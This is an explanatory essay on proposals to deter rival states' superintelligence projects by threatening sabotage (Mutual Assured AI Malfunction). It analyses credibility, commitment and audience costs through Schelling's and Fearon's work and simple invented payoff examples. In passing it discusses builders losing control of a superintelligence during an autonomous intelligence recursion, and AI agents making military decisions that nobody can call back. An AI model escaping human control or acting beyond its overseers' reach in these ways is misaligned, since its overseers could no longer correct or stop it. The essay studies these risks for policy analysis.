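# Commitment, discretion and risk in threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

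## What does it mean to deter a superintelligence project by threatening sabotage?

Deterrence by threatened sabotage is a proposed way to keep any state from building superintelligence on its own. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One government watches a rival's AI project and threatens to disable or delay it if it goes too far, hoping the threat alone will restrain the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

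The threatening state is the one that threatens sabotage, and the racing state is the one whose superintelligence project it wants to stop. A government can be both at once, which is why the deterrence is called "mutual". Sabotage means any act meant to disable or delay the project, from covert interference to missile strikes.

The proposal drew replies within weeks, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, replied later. The debate continues; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, cites the proposal alongside both critiques. Supporters and critics both use terms that strategists developed during the Cold War, so it helps to define those first.

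### The vocabulary of threats

To deter someone is to persuade them not to do something by making them expect to lose more than they would gain from it. An example of a deterrent threat is "One more step and I shoot", from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

Schelling distinguished deterrence from "compellence", his word for threats that make someone act, including threats that make them stop or undo what they are already doing. For example, in June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. They left after President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they did. For Schelling, the two kinds of threat differ mostly in timing and in who has to move first. Someone who deters can set up the threat and then wait, preferably forever,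 while someone who compels usually has to act first and has to set a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance.

Threats against AI projects fall between deterrence and compellence. Schelling noted that a threat against something the opponent is already doing has "some of the character of a compellent threat", and states and companies are already building ever stronger AI. Demanding that they stop is compellence, but demanding that they never take a particular step that nobody has yet taken is much closer to deterrence. This is one reason the choice of step matters so much for MAIM.

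Strategists also distinguish denial from punishment. Denial means convincing the other side that the attempt would fail, as when a country keeps enough troops on its border to stop an invasion. Punishment means convincing them that the attempt would hurt them even if it succeeded, as when the same country threatens to bomb the invader's capital. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, because the racing state loses what it was trying to build.

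Iskander Rehman and two colleagues objected in the RAND commentary that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a fair answer to the charge that the threat would be useless, but a weaker answer to the charge that it would not deter, since a state that races more slowly and carefully is still racing. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences once it expected a robust response.

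Credibility is the degree to which the target believes that a threat would be carried out. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The troops are the same in both cases, but it is harder for an outsider to see why the United States would have to fight for France. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as one possible future for AI, likewise distinguishes the deterring state's ability to carry out its threat from its will to follow through, and holds that it needs both.

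A red line is a stated act or threshold that is supposed to trigger a response. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself. Hendrycks and Khoja use the term for AI development thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Writers disagree about how precise these thresholds must be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* requires red lines that are clear, that others can monitor, and that the deterring state has plainly communicated. Hendrycks and Khoja think precise lines help but regard them as one tool among several.

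### Why a rival's superintelligence would look like a threat

The case for MAIM starts from the claim that a state that builds superintelligence gives its rivals reason to be afraid, whether or not it keeps control of the system. In the simple version given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that keeps control can undermine its rivals' security, while a state that loses control may endanger every state, including itself.

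For the case where a state keeps control of its superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja imagine that it alone has superhuman scientists and engineers, and can therefore invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else can respond. The danger they stress most is to nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. In a podcast interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines and AI that helps design a missile shield good enough to blunt a counterattack. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a rival's promise never to use such powers would be worth much, and remark that American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia.

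In the other scenario, the people who built the system lose control of it, so the racing state's intentions hardly matter. Its allies would have as much to fear as its enemies.

The dilemma is attractive as an argument because a government need not settle whether anyone can control a superintelligence. One reader made this point in the comments on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper on the web forum LessWrong (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A government that thinks the control problem is nonsense can still be frightened, as long as it thinks superintelligence is possible.

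It does have to think that, though, and it also has to think that one state could get there far enough ahead for the lead to be decisive. The policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the last part, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. The reply depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous research. Using AI as an assistant, as researchers do today, does not count. In the interview, Hendrycks described a hypothetical company with around 200 researchers that trains an AI to do their work at a world-class level, then runs 100,000 copies around the clock, each at a hundred times human speed. These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate, but they show why a lead of a few months might no longer be small.

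A recursion also makes loss of control more likely, because humans would supervise very little of the design work. Both branches of the dilemma could therefore result from a recursion, which is why MAIM's proponents single it out as a red line. Another advantage of this red line, in Schelling's terms, is that a state can be told not to start a recursion.

Whether it would work as a red line is disputed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival had time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. They add that if a recursion did prove too close to superintelligence, states could agree on earlier red lines. The answer depends heavily on how long a recursion would take, and nobody has observed a full one.

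### The ladder from espionage to broader hostilities

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with espionage, which the threatening state uses to learn how far its rival's project has progressed. Espionage does no harm by itself, but every later step depends on it. The second step is covert sabotage, which the threatening state does not admit to. The third is overt cyberattacks, which the rival can no longer mistake for bad luck.

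If those steps fail, some leaders may consider kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on AI data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "likely unnecessary". The top rung is broader hostilities, in which states in dire circumstances escalate as they would in other conflicts or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The threat becomes punishment in the full sense only on this rung. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attacks" for attacks on a rival's AI project on any rung, which explains the acronym MAIM.

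The escalation ladder is supposed to give governments options between protesting and bombing, and a way to communicate through their actions. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a threatening state that gradually steps up its interventions to show that its discomfort is growing and that it is prepared to go further. If the racing state ignores every step and fortifies its project, the threatening state has at least learned that its rival is determined to continue.

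There is some tension in this when the sabotage is covert. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, the ability to tell who carried out an attack, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing where it would come from. That seems right about fear in general, but sabotage that the victim blames on faulty equipment conveys no discomfort and no warning. A government that wants its sabotage to send a message therefore has to give up some secrecy.

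The lower rungs are also available only while AI projects remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a rather narrow window in which security at the leading projects is good enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but poor enough for rival governments to observe and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly endorses this kind of deterrence as an alternative to racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across the board. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. Proponents of MAIM accept this and ask states not to harden their AI projects so much that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation.

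### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a descriptive claim and a prescriptive one, which are easy to confuse. Under the heading "MAIM Is the Default", Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the standoff already exists: AI projects are exposed and rivals have a strong motive to interfere, so a bid for dominance would meet with sabotage whether or not anybody had planned for it. The paper also argues that states should maintain the standoff and make it steadier. The Center for AI Safety advocates this when presenting the paper to the public, writing that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

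A commenter on the LessWrong post complained that the document kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that they were a good idea, as if its authors hoped to bring them about by predicting them.

Hendrycks qualified the descriptive claim within weeks of publication. He told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and was not saying that China was currently discussing anything of the sort. A reader commenting on the Center's newsletter passed on a sharper point from the writer Robert Wright: if the projections are right, a rational adversary of the United States should already be sabotaging American projects, and apparently none is. However, from outside, successful covert sabotage would look much like no sabotage. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) reported that China's state security minister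 had written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This is evidence that fear between the rivals is real and has reached ministers, but not that anyone has threatened sabotage or held back because of such a threat.

By September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja had distinguished more carefully between the default situation and MAIM in the full sense. By default, they say, states would have an impulse to attack a rival's project, but no agreed signals or limits, and there would be a real danger of acting too early on poor intelligence. MAIM in the full sense is the regime that states could build from that impulse. This descriptive claim is more modest and more plausible, but it no longer establishes that there is a working deterrent to maintain. Someone could accept that the temptation to sabotage is real and still think that organising it into a regime is a mistake.

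Several concrete measures are meant to turn the impulse to sabotage a rival's project into a deterrence regime. States would clarify the escalation ladder, discuss where their red lines lie, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would not endanger a population. They would also allow some verification of their projects, perhaps including AI-assisted inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty.

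Hendrycks and colleagues also write that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge". In the strict sense, this means that both sides know of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. A president's private determination to act would deter nobody. Yet the paper describes nothing that would bind a government to carry out its threat. Clearer escalation ladders help the racing state understand what might happen to it, and remote data centres limit the damage if it does. Even with these measures, the threatening state's leaders can still decide on the day to do nothing, and both sides know it.

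### Attack first, or attack in return

MAIM's name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAD, each side keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to devastate the attacker afterwards, and the prospect of this retaliation is supposed to deter the attack. Under MAIM, a rival sabotages the racing state's project before that state has used its AI against anyone, to keep the dangerous AI from ever existing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAD as retaliation and MAIM as preemption, and they compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

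This literature does not always use its terms consistently. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for striking to stop an imminent attack, and "prevention" for striking at a more distant danger. The 2025 paper speaks of preventive sabotage and the later essay of preemptive sabotage, and which word fits would depend on how close the racing state actually was to superintelligence. The paper's conclusion also refers to a "retaliatory response", which belongs to the nuclear case. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that the two differ in many ways.

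The reversal changes what the threatening state has to know. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a government has to rely on its spies to judge whether a rival's project is approaching superintelligence. The result of sabotage is also less certain than that of nuclear retaliation. One of the LessWrong readers observed that under MAD a country that attacks can be sure of being hit in return, whereas a racing state might hope that its cyberdefences had become too good for sabotage to work, or that it no longer needed all of its data centres.

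A leader who orders nuclear retaliation has already suffered an attack and, in the worst case, has little left to lose, whereas a leader who orders the sabotage of an AI project governs a country that is still unharmed. On the other hand, retaliation cannot undo the attack, while sabotage might stop the project. This is a reason to believe the threat, and proponents of MAIM can fairly point to it. They also need the standoff to hold for only some years, until states can move to arrangements that are easier to verify.

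Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics should stop judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, since it needs neither retaliation nor attribution to work. That may be so, but it does need rivals to believe the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique in the web magazine AI Frontiers, describes MAIM as "a grim equilibrium sustained by credible threats of mutual sabotage". As several critics have said, the difficulty is making those threats credible.

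If the racing state has nuclear weapons, as the United States, China and Russia all do, sabotaging its most valuable project could start a war, and the danger is greater at higher rungs of the escalation ladder. The threatening state would be accepting that risk to stop something that might be years away or might never work, so its leaders would have good reason to wait for better intelligence or try another round of talks. The racing state may therefore doubt that the threatening state would risk a war it badly wants to avoid. Schelling gave two accounts of how such a threat can still be believed. The threatener can give up the freedom to back down, or it can start a process that may run out of its control. MAIM as proposed does not clearly do either.

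## Why can giving up the freedom to back down make a threat believable?

Some threats are believable because the threatener would obviously want to carry them out. A shop that threatens to match a competitor's price cuts is announcing what it would do anyway. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is more concerned with threats like a driver's threat to ram any car that does not give way. The driver would have no reason to ram a car, even one that did not give way, and other motorists know it. But if they believed the threat, they would give way, and the driver would gain a lot without a collision.

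Schelling's answer was to make the threat true. The essay, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), uses the example of buying a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the seller to accept $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 is unconvincing, since the seller can guess that the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Even a price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more.

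In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled thinking of this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, then spending five years watching it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### The sabotage threat as a game

The same reasoning applies to threats against an AI project. Suppose the racing state first chooses whether to stop or race, and the threatening state then chooses whether to sabotage. The numbers here are invented and measure each side's gain or loss compared with the outcome if the racing state stops.

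| What happens | Racing state | Threatening state |
|---|---|---|
| The racing state stops | 0 | 0 |
| It races and nobody interferes | +10 | −6 |
| It races and suffers sabotage | −5 | −9 |

The threatening state loses more by sabotaging than by standing aside, because sabotage invites retaliation and perhaps war. A government that feared superintelligence enough would prefer sabotage, so its threat would be believable even if it remained free to back down.

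Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then the earlier ones. The threatening state chooses last. If its rival has raced, the threatening state loses 9 by sabotaging and 6 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The racing state can predict this. It expects to gain 10 by racing and nothing by stopping, so it races. The threat fails, even though the racing state would much rather stop than suffer sabotage.

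Now suppose the threatening state has arranged to incur a penalty of 4 if it backs down. It would then lose 6 plus 4, or 10, by doing nothing, so sabotage, at 9, is the smaller loss. Any penalty above 3 has this effect, because 3 is the difference between 9 and 6. The racing state now expects to lose 5 if it races, so it stops. The threatening state then neither carries out the sabotage nor incurs the penalty. It loses nothing instead of 6 because it made backing down worse for itself.

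A penalty for backing down that is too small is worse than no penalty. With a penalty of 2, the threatening state loses 8 if it backs down and 9 if it carries out the threat, so it backs down. The racing state knows this and is not deterred, and the threatening state ends up 2 worse off than if it had kept quiet.

Binding itself is also risky for the threatening state, because the rival might race anyway. The rival's leaders might not have understood the commitment, or they might trust their defences too much. If the chance that the rival races anyway is *q*, a state that has bound itself loses 9 with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is 9*q*. If it stays unbound, it loses 6 for certain. Binding itself is the better choice only if 9*q* is less than 6, so *q* must be below two thirds.

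The threshold is as high as two thirds only because it assumes that an unbound threat would deter nobody. But a racing state can't be sure what a frightened government will do, so even an unbound threat might deter it. If an unbound threat left only an even chance of racing, the average loss without a commitment would be 3, and binding would reduce that loss only if *q* were below one third. In general, the commitment has to cut the chance of racing by more than a third.

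### Burned bridges, tripwires and delegated decisions

An army can commit itself to fighting by burning the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, the army may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, which gives the enemy a reason to advance. Once the bridge is gone, the army can only fight, and the enemy has to decide whether it wants a battle. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack. When Xenophon had to attack a hill himself, he left the defenders a way out. In the sabotage game, burning the bridge would mean removing the option of doing nothing.

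Most commitments make retreat more damaging but still possible. A tripwire force is a small body of troops that could not win a battle but whose deaths would draw its government into the war. Schelling's example is West Berlin, where an Allied garrison of about 12,000, including 7,000 Americans, faced the whole Soviet army. His answer to what so few soldiers could do was "Bluntly, they can die." The United States could not have ignored their deaths, and it had no graceful way to withdraw them under attack. By Schelling's account, the American government used the same reasoning when it asked Congress for authority to keep Army divisions in Europe in peacetime. He also thought that fighting over Berlin might get out of anyone's control, which is a separate reason to fear it.

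A government can also hand the decision to someone with less reason to hesitate. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Schelling cites a starker case, a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. The directive was probably meant for discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of it would have had less to gain by threatening ministers in Oslo. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that delegating military decisions to AI agents might make a threat more credible, but that the rival may then doubt that anyone could call the attack off.

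A government can also stake its reputation. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa (now Taiwan). Schelling read it as a public ceremony, staged mainly for the Soviet Union and China, that made an American retreat more humiliating. Reputational commitments support one another, since a government that gives way in one place will find it harder to convince anyone elsewhere. But they lose value if a government makes too many.

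Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Just before a road accident, there may be a moment when only one driver can still prevent it, and the law holds that driver responsible. In bargaining, putting the opponent in that position is an advantage. If one driver is going too fast to stop and the other can see this, the other has to give way.

A state that threatens sabotage starts at a disadvantage. Its rival acts first by racing, which leaves the threatening state with the last chance to avoid a clash, and it can do so by doing nothing. If the threatening state commits itself to sabotage, the racing state has the last chance instead, because sabotage will follow unless it stops racing.

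### What a commitment needs

The other side has to know about the commitment. A house buyer who makes the $5,000 bet in secret only loses flexibility. Governments can fail to communicate a commitment even when they try hard. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea, but the Americans kept advancing. Schelling could not tell whether they had missed the warning, misunderstood it or disbelieved it.

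Staking a government's reputation on a threat requires even more openness. Schelling notes that a government can do this only if its audience can see both the threat and whether the government kept to it. This is awkward for MAIM, because the first harmful step on its escalation ladder is covert sabotage, and voters can't punish a president for failing to carry out sabotage they would never have heard about.

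A commitment also has to be hard to undo. The seller could offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. That person wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they might well accept, and the buyer would be back to ordinary haggling.

A vague commitment also leaves room to back down. The Western commitment to West Berlin covered a clearly bounded area with Western troops in it. The commitment to the city as a whole was less definite, and when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments decided they had no obligation to knock it down. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this. A red line at intelligence recursion would be much harder to draw than the edge of West Berlin, because AI systems can take over research from humans gradually.

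The threatening state must commit itself before its rival moves, because a threat can't deter something that has already happened. For the same reason, the best defence against a threat is to act before it is made, or to become unable to refrain from acting. Schelling gives the example of a traffic officer who writes the car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver. The officer can no longer cancel the ticket, so the driver gains nothing by making threats. A racing state that had already started an intelligence recursion, and could not stop it, would be in much the same position. If the threatening state had also bound itself by then, the two would get the clash that each was trying to avoid.

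### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling worked mostly with examples. The political scientist James Fearon later modeled the problem formally. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), leaders who want to show a rival how much they care about an issue can use two kinds of costly signal.

A leader can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down. Fearon's main example is the domestic audience cost, the penalty at home for making a threat and not carrying it out. A leader can instead sink costs, for example by mobilising troops. This costs money straight away but, in the pure case, does not change the later choice between fighting and backing down.

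In the model's equilibria, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, leaders never bluff by sending either signal and then giving way when challenged. Leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie hands creates a greater risk of war.

In the sabotage example, spending money in advance can't make the threat believable, because it makes every outcome worse by the same amount and leaves sabotage 3 worse than standing aside. Such sunk costs help only when the rival is unsure which kind of government it faces. Suppose it might be facing a more frightened government that would lose 12 if its rival raced unopposed. That government would sabotage without any commitment, since it would lose only 9 by doing so, but it has to prove that it is the frightened kind. It would pay up to 9 to prove this, because it would lose 9 if the rival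 doubted it and raced. The calmer government would pay at most 6 to pass for the frightened one. Spending 7 is therefore convincing, because only the frightened government would do it.

The frightened government has still spent 7, though. Tying its hands is attractive because it would have spent nothing if the threat worked. But the calmer government can tie its hands too. If it does and the rival races anyway, the calmer government will carry out an attack that it would otherwise have avoided.

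Fearon noted that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model does not explain. Branislav Slantchev's later model, in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), offers one explanation. Mobilising troops sinks costs because it costs money, and ties hands because it improves the chance of winning. Bluffing becomes possible when a single move does both.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types of signal to Fearon's two, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on carrying out the threat. Quek's types are the other two combinations. Instalment costs come later whether or not the sender carries out the threat, like the cost of running a military base abroad after building it. The sender incurs reducible costs now but can offset them later by carrying out the threat.

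President Kennedy used a reducible cost during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he moved the families of American personnel out of the Guantánamo naval base. Moving them was a burden, but it would have reduced the losses in a war. In the sabotage example, a government might spend 4 in advance on protection against retaliation, which cuts what it would lose by sabotaging from 9 to 5. Once it has spent the 4, it would lose 5 more by sabotaging but 6 by standing aside, so its threat is believable. Unlike a government that ties its hands, it has spent the 4 even if the threat works.

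Quek tested all four signals in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. They also read that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, worded to match one of the four signals. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

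| Signal | When X pays | Does the cost depend on what X does? | Rating at cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, X pays only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, X recovers it by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

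At the low level, only reducible costs made the threat more believable. For the other three kinds, a low cost was no better than none, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a stronger one. Even a high instalment cost did not differ significantly from no cost.

I would not put much weight on comparisons between the rows. Ratings of the four threats in the cost-0 column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have mattered a good deal. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging an imaginary dispute, although Quek cites another study in which members of an elite reacted to costly signals much as the public did.

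### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Most of the evidence on tied hands concerns audience costs. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for them with survey experiments that asked members of the public to judge hypothetical leaders in foreign crises. Across a wide range of conditions, respondents disapproved of leaders who made threats and then backed down. They disapproved more strongly when the leader had escalated further before backing down.

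This shows that the penalty is above zero, but in the sabotage example it had to be above 3. Trager and Vavreck (2011) raised this objection in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, arguing that Tomz had not compared audience costs with the costs of going to war, so the surveys could not settle whether a democratic leader's threats are credible.

Audience costs may well be too small to matter where AI is concerned. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and argue that a state might gain so much by breaking it that ordinary audience costs would not hold it back. Threats of sabotage are a slightly easier case, because the penalty for backing down only has to exceed what the state would gain by standing aside instead of sabotaging, which can be much less than everything at stake. If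 sabotage might lead to nuclear war, however, that gain is enormous too.

Historians and political scientists have also looked for audience costs in real crises, with little success. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, suspected that surveys exaggerate the effect by drawing more attention to the broken threat than news coverage might. They reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states, and studied several closely, favouring cases that should have suited the theory. They found hardly any sign of audience costs. They considered the Suez crisis of 1956 the clearest case of an ultimatum, and concluded that a democracy backed down in it without the public punishing its leader.

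Snyder and Borghard did find that the public punished some leaders who backed down when it had wanted tough action before the threat. In such cases it is hard to tell whether voters objected to the broken threat or just to the weak policy. They found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to use it.

This is partly because leaders rarely give up the freedom to back down. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them room to retreat.

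Leaders can also justify backing down by saying that the facts have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. In survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information. A government that had threatened to sabotage an AI project would nearly always have this excuse, since its estimate of the rival's progress would depend on intelligence that keeps changing.

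The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises. Quek reports that he found it hard to identify any case in which the mechanism "played much of a role at all". According to *Audience costs*, a set of course notes, Trachtenberg chose crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, and argued that for the theory to hold, the opponent had to understand the democratic leader's domestic difficulty. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had ignored how the theory had developed since Fearon's first version of it in 1994, and that the evidence in many of the cases was unpersuasive. Slantchev added that one of Trachtenberg's criticisms concerned a link between democracy and audience costs that the theory does not assert.

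Defenders of the theory reply more generally that if leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, and rivals give way to the threats that remain, then audience costs mostly affect behavior without any leader incurring them. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that we can see what happens to those leaders. This is fair, but we can learn rather little from those cases about the threats that succeeded.

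*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimates audience costs statistically for each country. In its model, higher costs make a country more willing to start disputes, because they commit it to standing firm and push its opponent to back down. But they also discourage opponents from starting disputes, and on balance larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful. The size of the costs depends partly on whether a country has a free press and on how it appoints and removes its leaders. If that is right, the US and Chinese governments may not be equally able to bind themselves with public threats. Schelling suggested in 1956 that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in this way.

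### Whether tripwires deter

The West Berlin garrison is weak evidence that tripwires work. The Soviet army never attacked it, but Soviet leaders had many other reasons to avoid a war with the United States, and one case can't show how much the garrison mattered.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, uses Cold War records to argue that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy were not trying to tie their own hands when they sent small forces to Europe, contrary to the usual history. He also doubts that such tripwire forces work very well, because rivals are often unlikely to believe that a few deaths would lead to a campaign of revenge. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) had already accused Schelling of misrepresenting the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam to fit his theory.

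Reiter claims more broadly that governments nearly always leave themselves a way out. For instance, every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains wording that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Leaders fear getting dragged into a war they would not have chosen, so they prefer to sink costs, which adds some credibility but leaves the decision open. He thinks governments avoid tying their hands partly because some of the methods would work.

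This preference is hard to reconcile with Fearon's result that leaders do better on average by tying hands, unless leaders think war would be far worse than the model allows or are less confident that the threat will succeed. The sabotage example depends heavily on how harmful war would be. If carrying out the threat did 60 units of harm to the threatening state instead of 9, the penalty for backing down would have to exceed 54 instead of 3. Binding itself would then benefit the state only if the chance that the rival races anyway were below one in ten.

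## How can a threat deter if nobody would carry it out on purpose?

A government that keeps the freedom to back down can still frighten a rival if it can create a real danger of a disaster that neither side would choose and neither fully controls. Schelling called a threat to raise that risk a "threat that leaves something to chance". He introduced the idea in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* and developed it in "The Manipulation of Risk", the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

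Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver could threaten to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat, because the driver wants to live. So the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. The car could now crash and kill them both, even though the driver would never choose to crash, and that risk remains until the hitchhiker gives in.

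This works only because the danger grows gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at exactly sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people often imagine, where someone can stand safely and decide whether to jump. A climber who steps onto the slope may slip despite trying not to, and drag down anyone on the same rope.

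### Chance and undisclosed choice

Leaders often warn that they "may" respond, not that they will. Schelling thought this was usually a weak threat. A government that says it may act admits that it still has a choice, so its rival can work out which option the government would prefer. If the rival goes ahead and nothing happens, it has even better evidence that the government prefers to hold back.

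A vague threat works differently when, in Schelling's words, "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". A government that wants to protect a neutral country from invasion could announce that it might or might not fight, depending on what suited it at the time. An invader who thinks the government would rather stay out will treat that as a bluff. Or the government could get its troops so entangled in the area that it does not itself know whether it could avoid a fight. The invader then faces a risk of war even if the government would rather stay out.

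A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the threatener could predict the outcome. In the earlier sabotage example, a threatening state that has not bound itself knows that it will stand aside. It may hide this from its rival, but that only creates doubt about its motives, which a well-informed rival would not have. With Schelling's kind of threat, even the threatener cannot predict the outcome, so better intelligence about its motives would not remove the danger.

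The chance can come from a false alarm, a mechanical fault, an officer who panics, a third country, or one side misreading the other. Schelling thought some of it also came from the ordinary way governments make decisions. A hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies the staff have finished, and how forcefully one adviser argues. He did not consider this view cynical, since even a government of cool-headed people cannot say in advance exactly what it would do in every crisis.

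The risk of accidental war may act as a threat even if nobody makes one. When tension rises, each side puts its forces on alert to protect itself, and forces on alert are more likely to start a war by mistake. A state that is thinking of causing a crisis has to take this risk into account.

The threat also keeps its force when a rival ignores it and escapes unharmed, unlike an ordinary bluff, which is exposed when someone calls it. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette learns very little about whether the game is safe. This helps the threatener but makes the theory harder to test, because a crisis that ends quietly is consistent with both a small risk of war and no risk.

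Schelling used the idea to reinterpret the American tripwire forces in Europe. He suggested thinking of them as a series of wires, each connected to a device that might or might not go off, rather than as a single wire that either works or fails. The risk grows with each wire an invader crosses. On this view, the prospect of even a small war that the West expected to lose could deter the Soviet Union, because any war between them might become much larger.

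Threatening a risk of war is also less dangerous than threatening certain war if the threat fails. When its rival presses on, a state that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of general war still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding it, while a state committed to certain war has none. Schelling thought this especially useful against an opponent that might have misunderstood the threat or lost control of its own allies and commanders. However, the target's risk shrinks by the same amount and may become too small to deter it.

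### A danger that the target can end

Schelling's ideal device is a small black box containing a roulette wheel. Once a day the wheel spins, and if a certain number comes up, the box starts a total war. The threatener shows the box to its enemy, explains the odds, and demonstrates that nobody can switch it off until the enemy complies. The threatener never has to claim that it would choose war.

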